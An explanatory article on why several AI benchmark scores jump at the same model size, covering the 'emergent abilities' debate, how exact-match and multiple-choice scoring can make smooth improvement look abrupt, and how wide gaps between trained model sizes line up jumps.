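# Shared scoring rules and simultaneous jumps across AI benchmarks

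## What counts as a sudden jump on a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of problems for an AI model, together with a rule for turning the model's answers into a score. Scores on many benchmarks climb gradually as models improve, but on others they stay near the level of guessing through several models and then rise steeply at the next one. Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers studying large language models have often seen several benchmarks jump at about the same model size. If five benchmarks jump at one new model, anyone judging how much better that model is must decide whether to count the jumps as five pieces of evidence or one. The five jumps together are much weaker evidence than they seem if the benchmarks share a scoring rule that makes steady progress look abrupt.

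### Tokens, size and pretraining loss

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). In most model families of the early 2020s, size and training compute grew together. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots scores against each, and the curves have much the same shape. DeepMind's Chinchilla is an exception to this pattern, since it has a quarter of the parameters of the company's earlier model Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train.

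Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The average of this cost over all the tokens in the test text is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity:

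L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A lower L is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so the two carry the same information, and Pachocki (2026) treats them as interchangeable in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported an L of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test set. These figures mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and GPT-4 about 40 percent.

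Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the number describes the model only as pretraining leaves it, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the number also depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes model families hard to compare.

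Within one family, though, loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Researchers call the formulas that describe this fall scaling laws, and Wei and colleagues note that the curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use a simple version for illustration:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. If α were −0.1, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about a fifth, whether from 100 million parameters to 1 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. No size is special on such a curve, so a sudden jump in a benchmark score at 13 billion parameters needs explaining.

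### One addition problem, five metrics

A benchmark combines a task, such as adding two numbers, with a metric, which is a rule for scoring the model's outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that these are separate choices. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, often reports several metrics for the same task.

Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* uses the problem 15 + 23. Suppose each digit is one token and three imaginary models, A, B and C, in order of size, attempt the problem. All three assign a probability of 0.6 to 3 as the first digit. For the second digit, model A assigns 0.7 to 7, which is wrong, and 0.1 to 8, which is correct; model B assigns them 0.5 and 0.4, and model C 0.4 and 0.5. Each model outputs its most probable digit, so A and B answer 37 and C answers 38.

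Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. Token edit distance counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, so lower is better. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target, which is here the product of its probabilities for 3 and 8.

Two further metrics need answer options. Here the options are 37 and 38, and each model's probability is split between them in the same ratio as before. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the most probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probabilities and the correct answer. For two options it reduces to (1 − p)², where p is the probability on 38, and again lower is better.

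| Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token edit distance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of 38 | −2.81 | −1.43 | −1.20 |
| Multiple-choice grade | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Log-probability and Brier score show most of the improvement between A and B. Exact match and multiple-choice grade show no improvement there, but give full credit for the smaller step from B to C. Scores like these two, which change nonlinearly or in steps with a model's per-token error rate, are called sharp, while scores that give graded credit are called smooth.

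Token edit distance belongs with the smooth scores, even though it looks like exact match in the table. The two look alike there because token edit distance depends only on what the model prints, and a two-digit answer with one digit wrong leaves little to grade. With five-digit answers, it would separate a model that gets four digits right from one that gets none. It doesn't measure numerical closeness, since 39 and 98 are both one replacement away from 38. Wei raises a related objection to partial credit in general, that 37 may be nearer to 38 than −2.591 is, but any scheme for rewarding that closeness would be arbitrary.

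The smallest difference in score a test set can show, called its resolution, is about 1 divided by the number of problems. On a test of 100 addition problems, a model that solves one in 500 on average will usually score zero.

### The 2022 definition of emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues named these jumps "emergent abilities", the term most people now use. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale, then climbs well above random. Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved problems and then a new one, with no further training.

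Arithmetic is the best-known example of a sudden jump. On a BIG-Bench task with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. The pattern also appears on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from history to law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

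The jump on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, came later still. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did not beat chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had suggested.

Several of these jumps coincide. Wei and colleagues report that performance on transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian jumps at around the same scale as arithmetic. In their list, longer addition, MMLU and a task about mapping concepts onto a text grid all first appear in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The next smaller version had 13 billion parameters, so an ability that would have appeared anywhere between those sizes is also listed at 175 billion.

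The model size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

### Sharpness, unpredictability and novelty

Calling an ability "emergent" can imply several claims, and one can be true without the others. Schaeffer and colleagues identify sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go instantly from absent to present, and unpredictability, meaning that it appears at a model size nobody foresaw. A third claim is novelty, meaning that the larger model does something different in kind.

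The BIG-Bench team measures sharpness by dividing the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the square root of the median squared change in score between neighbouring model sizes. The result is negative if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst. A family scoring 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 gets 40/10 = 4, while one scoring 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45 gets 43/1 = 43. The measure is crude because one small wobble can give a nearly flat series a high value. Schaeffer and colleagues also use it, but take a high value only as a hint of emergence.

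Any such number also depends on which model sizes developers trained. PaLM came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each step was roughly eightfold. Wei accepts that scores might rise continuously if the steps were small enough, but argues that the flat scores before the rise would still not predict it.

That reply is about unpredictability, which is different from steepness. Someone who knows the formula for a steep curve can predict it, and even a modest rise can surprise everyone. Wei contrasts GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which developers could predict from models using less than a thousandth of its compute, with other behaviours that cannot be predicted even from models with half the compute.

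Novelty is harder to pin down. Wei considers these abilities notable partly because the trainer never specifies them. A model trained to predict the next word also learns to add, for example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) set a stricter test, which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt in their survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. It requires evidence that the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description of its workings can predict its behaviour. Berti and colleagues conclude that an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A new ability can also appear without a jump. GPT-3 beat specialised systems on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with no task-specific training, which changed what a general-purpose model could do, yet Wei and colleagues describe its scaling curve there as smooth and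 predictable.

The argument over scoring rules concerns the first two claims. Schaeffer and colleagues say they doubt that the changes are sharp and unpredictable. In this argument, a jump is a rise in score between neighbouring models that is far larger than expected from the earlier trend, regardless of what happened inside the network.

### Model size, training time and release date

Models are "neighbouring" only relative to some order, and researchers use at least three. In the 2022 examples, they ordered models within one family by size or training compute. This order is the best for studying the effect of scale, because the developer keeps the recipe roughly constant while scaling up.

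A researcher can also test saved copies of one model from different points in its training run. Size and architecture stay fixed while the amount of training grows. The best-known abrupt change of this kind is grokking, in which a network starts, rather suddenly, to succeed on examples it has not seen, long after it has fitted its training examples. A jump during training can also appear as a jump between models of different sizes, if a small model finishes its run before the turning point and a larger one gets past it.

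Most public discussion of jumps now compares models by release date. In January, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, described the impression that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better but had tipped "across an invisible capability line" in coding. That could describe a sharp score crossing its threshold. But successive releases differ in much more than size. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI notes that when reasoning models arrived, developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computing power spent on each answer within the same few months, so the effects are hard to separate on a chart of scores by date.

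A smooth score can also change pace suddenly when plotted by date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This calculation doesn't use exact match. An explanation of why scores jump as models get larger, while loss falls steadily, therefore needs a further argument before it can explain a surge over time.

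### The rival positions

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the jumps reported up to 2023 probably came mainly from the researchers' choice of metric, and to a lesser extent from test sets too small to detect what smaller models could do. They argue that the per-token error rate fell smoothly as models grew. They do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

Wei answers that exact match is often the score people care about, and that at the time of writing there was no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict when exact match would rise. Wei adds that the jump remains on some tasks even under metrics that give partial credit.

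## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues support their argument with a short calculation. It starts with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow and ends with a score that stays near zero and then climbs. The example is a task whose answer is several tokens long, such as adding large numbers. From here on, L is the number of tokens in the answer and no longer the loss. The letter a is the scaling exponent α without its minus sign, so a larger a means the loss falls faster.

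### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose the loss on each token of the answer follows the power law introduced earlier:

loss per token = (N/c)^−a

Since the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, this means

p = exp(−(N/c)^−a)

When N equals c, the loss is 1 and p is about 0.37. As N grows, the loss shrinks towards 0 and p climbs smoothly towards 1.

Exact match gives credit only if all L tokens are correct. If each token is correct with probability p, whatever happened at the other tokens, the probabilities multiply:

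exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is simply the number of wrong tokens, as long as the output has the right length. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number is

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The true distance is a little larger, because a model may also add tokens or leave some out. Schaeffer and colleagues ignore this, since they had no good model of how often it happens. For an answer of five tokens, the two formulas give these values:

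| p | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 means 1.5 fewer wrong tokens per answer and raises exact match by 30 percentage points. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.99 means only 0.95 fewer wrong tokens but raises exact match by 62 points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the slope of exact match with respect to p as L × p^(L−1). With five tokens, one extra percentage point of p therefore adds about 0.3 points of exact match at p = 0.5 and about 3.3 points at p = 0.9, while edit distance falls by 0.05 in both cases.

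These formulas apply to a model that picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The three models in the earlier addition problem always output their most probable token. For models like those, p is the share of tokens for which the correct token is the most probable, and that share can't be calculated directly from the loss.

Other scoring rules can also turn steady improvement into a jump. ROUGE-L-Sum, which researchers use to grade summaries, compares an output with one or more reference texts by matching words that appear in the same order. It can combine partial matches from several references. If an output of five words shares its first two with one reference and its first, third and fifth with another, four of the five count as matched. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, the score fell sharply when the per-token error rate rose slightly, for instance from 0.05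 to 0.1.

### Longer answers shift the curve without steepening it

It seems to follow that longer answers produce sharper jumps. Plotted against p, they do. On a 20-token answer, exact match is only 0.12 at p = 0.9 but 0.82 at p = 0.99. But charts of emergent abilities have model size along the bottom, on a logarithmic scale, and there the result is different. Putting the formula for p into p^L gives

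exact match ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^−a)

Moving the factor L inside the bracket multiplies c by L^(1/a). A model therefore needs L^(1/a) times as many parameters to get the same score on an L-token answer as on a one-token answer. For a five-token answer, that is five times as many parameters if a = 1 and 25 times as many if a = 0.5. On a logarithmic axis of model size, this constant factor shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape.

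The same formula shows how steep the curve is. Exact match reaches 10 percent when L × (N/c)^−a falls to 2.30 and 90 percent when it falls to 0.105, a ratio of about 21.9. L cancels out of this ratio, so a model family has to grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/a) to go from 10 to 90 percent, however long the answer is.

| Exponent a | Growth in size from 10% to 90% exact match |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4-fold |
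| 2 | 4.7-fold |
| 1 | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 480-fold |
| 0.076 | about 4 × 10^17-fold |

Zhao and Ren write that longer chains of steps produce "sharper apparent thresholds". Whether they do depends on how p changes with size. Suppose that instead of following the power law, the odds of a correct token, p/(1 − p), grow in proportion to N. A one-token answer then needs an 81-fold increase in size to go from 10 to 90 percent, and a five-token answer needs about a 27-fold increase. For still longer answers, the required increase approaches about 22-fold but never falls below it. Longer answers can therefore sharpen the rise somewhat in this case, but they can't make it abrupt.

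Improvement on longer answers can still look more abrupt on a chart, because exact match rises quickly from near zero but approaches 100 percent slowly. With a = 1, doubling the model's size raises exact match from 1 to 10 percent, and tripling it raises exact match from 0.1 to 10 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes more than a tenfold increase in size. If the answer is short, even the smallest model tested may already be past the fast rise, so the chart shows only a gentle climb. With a longer answer, the chart also shows the flat start and the fast rise.

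### Why the exponent has to be large

Since length doesn't make the curve steeper, the steepness has to come from *a*. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that overall loss on text fell as model size grew, with an exponent of about 0.076. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would require the impossible growth shown in the last row of the table. A real jump in exact match requires the loss on the answer's tokens to fall much faster than the loss on text in general.

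Loss could plausibly fall faster on arithmetic than on training text as a whole. The digits of a sum follow entirely from the question, so a model can in principle drive its loss on them to zero, while much ordinary text remains unpredictable to any model. Sums are also a tiny share of most training text, so a fast improvement on them would barely change the average loss. But Schaeffer and colleagues assume a suitable fall in loss rather than deriving it. They say their argument does not need a power law in particular. Any smooth improvement in p will do if it is fast enough, but the calculation does not explain why improvement would be fast on one task and slow on another.

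A sharp rise can require a very large exponent. Slides on Schaeffer and colleagues from a Stanford reading group in March 2026 illustrate one with an exponent of 10, more than a hundred times the exponent for overall loss. With that exponent, exact match goes from 10 to 90 percent while the model grows by only 36 percent. A model family whose loss on a task fell that fast would have improved abruptly by any ordinary standard, even though the curve has no break.

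Measured exponents can be far smaller. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models, an open family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They fitted nearly the same formula, but with training compute in place of size and an added constant that does not shrink as compute grows. The exponent was about 0.12 when a model had one attempt at each problem, and about 0.375 when it had 10,000 attempts and needed only one success. Even at 0.375, raising the success rate from 10 to 90 percent would take about 3,700 times as much compute. In the one-attempt fit, the constant was about 2, which would keep the success rate below 14 percent with any amount of compute.

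The formula describes many benchmarks well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 12 of them, again using compute instead of size. They chose it because some scores rose slowly, then faster, then slowly again, and a plain power law in accuracy cannot produce that pattern. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing scored zero. Fits to smaller models predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about two percentage points. However, each benchmark needed its own exponent, and Krajewski and colleagues leave open what determines it.

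The scoring rule therefore accounts for part of a jump. It hides early progress, then shows later progress over a much narrower range of model sizes. The width of that range depends on how fast the model improves at the task. When each model on the chart is at least eight times the size of the one before, even a 22-fold increase in size fits into two steps.

### Thresholds in multiple-choice questions

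Multiple-choice grade can jump even when the task doesn't require a long answer. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct option from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the grade from 0 to 1, while the squared error falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. With more options, the grade can change at a different probability. On a question with four options, a probability of 0.3 on the correct one gets a grade of 1 if the others have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but 0.45 gets a grade of 0 if another option has 0.5.

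A benchmark averages over many questions, so its score jumps only if many of them flip from wrong to right at similar model sizes. Suppose small models get half of a two-option test right by luck, and the remaining questions flip one after another as models grow. If the flips are spread evenly between 100 million and 1 trillion parameters on a logarithmic scale, the score rises by 12.5 points with each tenfold increase in size. If they all happen between 10 and 20 billion parameters, the score goes from 50 to 100 percent within one doubling of size. The grading rule is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

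Benchmark design gives some reason to expect the flips to be spread out. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of what models gain from repeated attempts, conjectures that benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty and avoid those that are too easy or too hard. Three-digit additions probably vary less in difficulty than MMLU questions. The jump on MMLU is therefore harder to explain by thresholds alone, because questions on history and law would have to flip at about the same model size as questions on physics.

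Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a more general version of this idea. It starts from a latent score, a quantity that the benchmark doesn't report, such as how strongly the model favours the correct answer. In Zhao's example the latent score z rises steadily with the logarithm of size:

z = k × ln N + b

Suppose a model's ability z improves steadily with size, at rate k from a starting level b. The benchmark gives a score of 1 if z is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The reported score then jumps from 0 to 1 at the size where z crosses τ, although z itself has no jump.

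This picture also fits a model that always outputs its most probable token. At any given size, such a model gives the same answer to a question every time, so it is either always right or always wrong on that question, whereas the p^L formula gives each question a probability of success.

For a whole benchmark, Zhao lets the latent score z vary from question to question and takes the reported score to be the probability that z exceeds the threshold. The less z varies, the faster the reported score rises with size. Suppose the values of z form a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the improvement in z from a tenfold increase in size. Going from 10 to 90 percent then takes about a 370-fold increase in size. If the standard deviation is a tenth as large, it takes only a 1.8-fold increase. How fast the score rises depends on the exponent a in the p^L formula, and on k divided by the standard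 deviation in this one. Someone has to measure these quantities for each benchmark before using either formula to predict whether its score will jump.

Zhao also describes a kind of jump that comes from averaging. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the questions are easy and half are hard. Four models, in order of size, score 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent on the hard half. On the easy half they score 80, 70, 60 and 70 percent, perhaps because the middle models have learned a pattern that gives wrong answers on easy questions. The overall score stays at 40 percent for the first three models and then rises to 50, although the score on the hard half improved by 10 points each time.

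### Small test sets turn low scores into zeros

The p^L formula also shows how easily exact match can fall below the resolution of a test. If p = 0.3 and the answer has five tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. On a test of 100 problems, such a model gets none right about 78 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.00243)^100 ≈ 0.78

With 1,000 problems, the chance of a score of zero falls to about 9 percent. The chance of at least one correct answer reaches 95 percent at about 1,230 problems.

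Edit distance is much less affected by this problem because every token contributes to it. On a test of 100 five-token answers, the model with p = 0.3 would get an expected 3.5 tokens wrong per answer, with a standard error of only about 0.1 if errors are independent. A weaker model with p = 0.1 would average 4.5. Edit distance would easily distinguish the two models, but both would probably score zero on exact match.

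A small test set therefore makes the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. A reader of the chart would think the smaller models cannot do the task at all, when they succeed once in several hundred tries. But a small test set cannot create the rise that follows. A score of 60 percent on 100 problems is reasonably accurate, and a bigger test set would not lower it to 5 percent.

### What happens when errors are not independent

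Going from p to p^L assumes that each token's chance of being correct doesn't depend on whether the others are correct. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this "is not true". When adding two numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. In an appendix, the researchers also call the assumption of a constant error rate "empirically false" and joke about the lack of rigor in a step they use there to reach p^L.

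For a single question, the formula p^L can hold even if the tokens aren't independent. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on those before it. The probability of a fully correct answer is the probability that the first token is correct, times the probability that the second is correct given a correct first token, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability, and it always holds. Zhao and Ren use it to get the same formula without assuming independence, by defining their version of p as the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Loss on a reference answer uses the same conditional probabilities, because the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. Even if these probabilities differ from token to token, p^L is exact when p is their geometric mean.

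Edit distance depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose that once a model gets one token wrong, it gets every later token wrong too. For five tokens, the expected distance is then 4.0 at p = 0.5, 2.3 at p = 0.8 and 0.15 at p = 0.99, compared with 2.5, 1 and 0.05 if errors are independent. With these dependent errors, the distance falls more between 0.8 and 0.99 than between 0.5 and 0.8, just as exact match rises more over that range, so edit distance is a smooth score only to the extent that models recover from their mistakes.

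Differences between questions matter more. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of tokens right on a test of five-token answers. Exact match is 0.8 if four in five answers are perfect and the rest are wrong in every token, but it is 0 if every answer has exactly one wrong token. The formula gives 0.33, but exact match could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 with the same average p.

On most tests, some questions are harder than others, which makes exact match higher than the formula predicts. If p is 1 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, the average is still 0.8, but exact match is 0.54. Zhao and Ren give a similar warning about repeated attempts. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, two attempts still solve only half of them, while a calculation using the average success rate of one half would predict three quarters.

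These differences weaken the distortion that the mirage argument relies on. In the extreme case, where each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals p, so scoring whole answers adds no curvature. If exact match jumped on such a test, token edit distance would jump too. Less extreme differences in difficulty also spread out the rise, because questions reach a given score at different model sizes.

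Schaeffer and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that its curves look like the published ones. That resemblance is weak support by itself, because applying a threshold to a latent score can produce a similar curve from different assumptions. A better test is to score the same model outputs in more than one way.

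## Why many benchmarks can jump at the same model

When several benchmarks jump at the same model, a single factor, or common cause, may have produced all the jumps. Engineers who design backup systems have to guard against the same problem, which they call common-cause failure, in which one event disables several backups together. For example, an aircraft carries several copies of an important sensor so that a single fault won't mislead the crew, but the copies help only if they fail for separate reasons.

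A failure of this kind preceded the crash of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in 2008. The plane had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers rinsed the plane without shielding the sensors properly, and water entered at least two of them and later froze. According to the French accident report, quoted on the aviation website Code7700, the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the crew didn't notice. Two readings that close would normally suggest both sensors were working.

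Working sensors also agree, because the plane really is at a certain angle, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether the common cause is in the instruments or in what they measure. Scores on several benchmarks could likewise jump together because the benchmarks share a scoring rule, or because the model has gained a skill that many of the tasks need. Either way, five jumps are weaker evidence than five independent results, but if the cause is a new skill, the model has really changed.

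### What a shared scoring rule leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that annotators had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules, multiple-choice grade or exact match. A rule that many benchmarks share can make all their curves steep, but it doesn't make them steep at the same model size.

The p^L model shows why. Exact match reaches 50 percent when L × (N/c)^−a equals ln 2, which happens at this number of parameters:

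N = c × (L / ln 2)^(1/a)

Tasks with the same scoring rule, answer length and curve shape can still jump at different model sizes, because the constant c can differ from task to task. For example, if two tasks have five-token answers and a = 1, but c is 1 billion for one and 100 billion for the other, the first reaches 50 percent at about 7.2 billion parameters and the second at about 720 billion.

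Published results show a similar spread. MMLU and Word in Context both give credit only for choosing the correct option. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* reports that scores rise above chance beyond 10^22 FLOPs for MMLU and beyond 10^24 for Word in Context, so something other than the scoring rule must determine where each jump occurs.

### How wide gaps between models line up the jumps

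A size series is the set of sizes at which a developer trained and tested one model family. If scores on a test improve anywhere between two consecutive sizes, the improvement appears to happen at the larger one.

Suppose several exact-match tests have the same c and a and differ only in the length of their answers, from 2 to 10 tokens. By the formula above, the model sizes at which they reach 50 percent span a factor of 5^(1/a), which is fivefold if a = 1. PaLM's sizes were about eightfold apart, so all of the tests can cross 50 percent between one PaLM model and the next size up.

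For example, let the two-token test reach 50 percent at 10 billion parameters. The five-token test then gets there at 25 billion and the ten-token test at 50 billion. At PaLM's three sizes, the model predicts these scores:

| Answer length | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 42% | 89% | 99% |
| 5 tokens | 11% | 76% | 97% |
| 10 tokens | 1% | 57% | 94% |

Scores on all three tests rise most at 62 billion parameters because the developer skipped intermediate sizes. If the developer had instead trained models with 8, 16, 32 and 64 billion parameters, the three scores would have passed 50 percent at three different models.

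This explanation has limits even in the favourable case. Only the ten-token test starts near zero, so only that one looks like an emergent ability. The fivefold range also has to fit inside a single eightfold gap between models, or some of the tests would pass 50 percent one model later than the rest. If the range could start anywhere on a logarithmic scale with equal probability, it would fit only about 23 percent of the time.

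A smaller exponent widens the range, so it is harder to fit in a gap between model sizes. With a = 0.5, the range is 25-fold, too wide for either of PaLM's gaps, though it could still fit in the largest gap in DeepMind's Gopher family, from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.375 for repeated attempts at GSM8K. With that exponent, the range would be about 73-fold in training compute, slightly wider than PaLM's entire series.

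PaLM's developers reported in 2022 that many BIG-Bench tasks showed discontinuous improvements as the model grew. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 3 BIG-Bench tasks as first appearing in the 8-billion-parameter version, 14 in the 62-billion version and 25 in the 540-billion version. The three at 8 billion can't be jumps within the family, since PaLM had no smaller version. The other 39 could first appear at only two sizes, so at least 20 had to appear at the same one. The 25 at 540 billion are not far above that minimum. The count leaves out tasks that GPT-3 or LaMDA had already managed, so it doesn't cover every jump in PaLM.

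GPT-3 fits the explanation better. Wei lists 17 BIG-Bench tasks as emergent in GPT-3, and 15 of them emerge at 175 billion parameters. That version is 13 times as large as the next smaller one, whereas every other step in the series was less than threefold.

LaMDA is a harder case because its sizes roughly doubled at each step, yet Wei lists eight tasks as first appearing at 137 billion parameters. That version also trained on more than twice as much text as the next smaller one, so the step in compute was 4.6-fold, still slightly too small to span the fivefold range. The list may be imprecise here, since it includes unscrambling words, a jump that Wei and colleagues place near LaMDA's jump in arithmetic, at 68 billion.

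Wide gaps between model sizes also help explain why MMLU subjects as different as history and physics improved together. Wei counts 44 MMLU subjects as emerging in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, compared with 7 in the 7-billion version. The larger version used about 66 times as much compute, according to figures from Wei and colleagues. History and physics could have improved at different points within that gap. The gap doesn't explain why the average score had stayed at the level of guessing while the models grew 17-fold, from 417 million parameters to 7 billion.

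The best way to fill wide gaps between model sizes is to test more models. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues review, used a public leaderboard of open models to analyse 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. On all 12 benchmarks, scores changed continuously with size, without a sharp transition, and sometimes fell as models grew. This supports the idea that testing only a few sizes exaggerates jumps, but the leaderboard mixes many model families and training recipes. If each family jumped at a different size, the overall trend could still be smooth.

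### Improvement that the tasks share

The calculation for PaLM assumed that all the tests had the same c. This assumption matters as much as the wide gaps, because tests whose values of c differ a hundredfold would not jump together in either gap. Values of c are similar only if the tasks improve roughly in step, which needs a separate explanation.

One possible reason is a change in training that helps many tasks. This may be why the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including Persian questions, English reading comprehension, logic puzzles and guessing films from emojis. All three model families were scored by the same rules, and this PaLM model was the smallest of the three, so neither the metric nor size can explain the difference. Wei and colleagues point to PaLM's training data, which contained more code and more languages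 than LaMDA's, and to the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. But they selected these tasks because PaLM did better on them, so we can't tell from the 14 tasks how often a change in training improves many tasks at once.

Scores on several tasks may also jump together because the tasks depend on the same level of general language skill. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks at many points during training. On some tasks, scores stayed near guessing until pretraining loss fell below a critical value, and then rose abruptly. Loss often predicted the scores regardless of model size. If several tasks have about the same critical loss, scores on all of them will jump at the first model in a series whose loss is below it.

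The tasks with this pattern included MMLU, the maths benchmark GSM8K, a Chinese exam similar to MMLU and a Chinese version of GSM8K. These are closer to two kinds of task than four. Loss also doesn't fully predict a model's abilities. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found two models with matching perplexity but very different abilities on downstream tasks.

Benchmark scores do not all rise together. In Sun and Wang's data, scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning were closely linked, but mathematics and truthfulness scores varied more independently and were sometimes negatively related to general reasoning. A single underlying factor that raises every score would not produce that pattern.

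All the benchmark scores at a given model size usually come from one trained network, so chance differences in its training can also affect many scores at once. Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from Zhilin Zhao's, repeated part of the training of two small models with 80 random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Berti and colleagues report that on some training mixtures, the MMLU results fell into separate clusters of better and worse runs. If a developer got a bad run at one size and a good run at the next size up, several benchmarks might jump together at the larger size.

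### One new ability behind many scores

Sometimes one ability depends on another. Wei lists two techniques that begin to help at the 68-billion-parameter version of LaMDA. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In self-consistency, it does this several times and takes the most common answer. Repeating the process doesn't help a model that can't reason usefully in writing, so both techniques unsurprisingly start working at the same size and largely reflect the same change in the model.

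A much broader possible explanation is in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Most of the jumps reported in 2022 came from few-shot tests, which supply such examples. A small model that can't use the examples might fail at arithmetic, word puzzles and translation, while a larger model that can use them might improve on all three. The jumps would then all reflect the same real ability.

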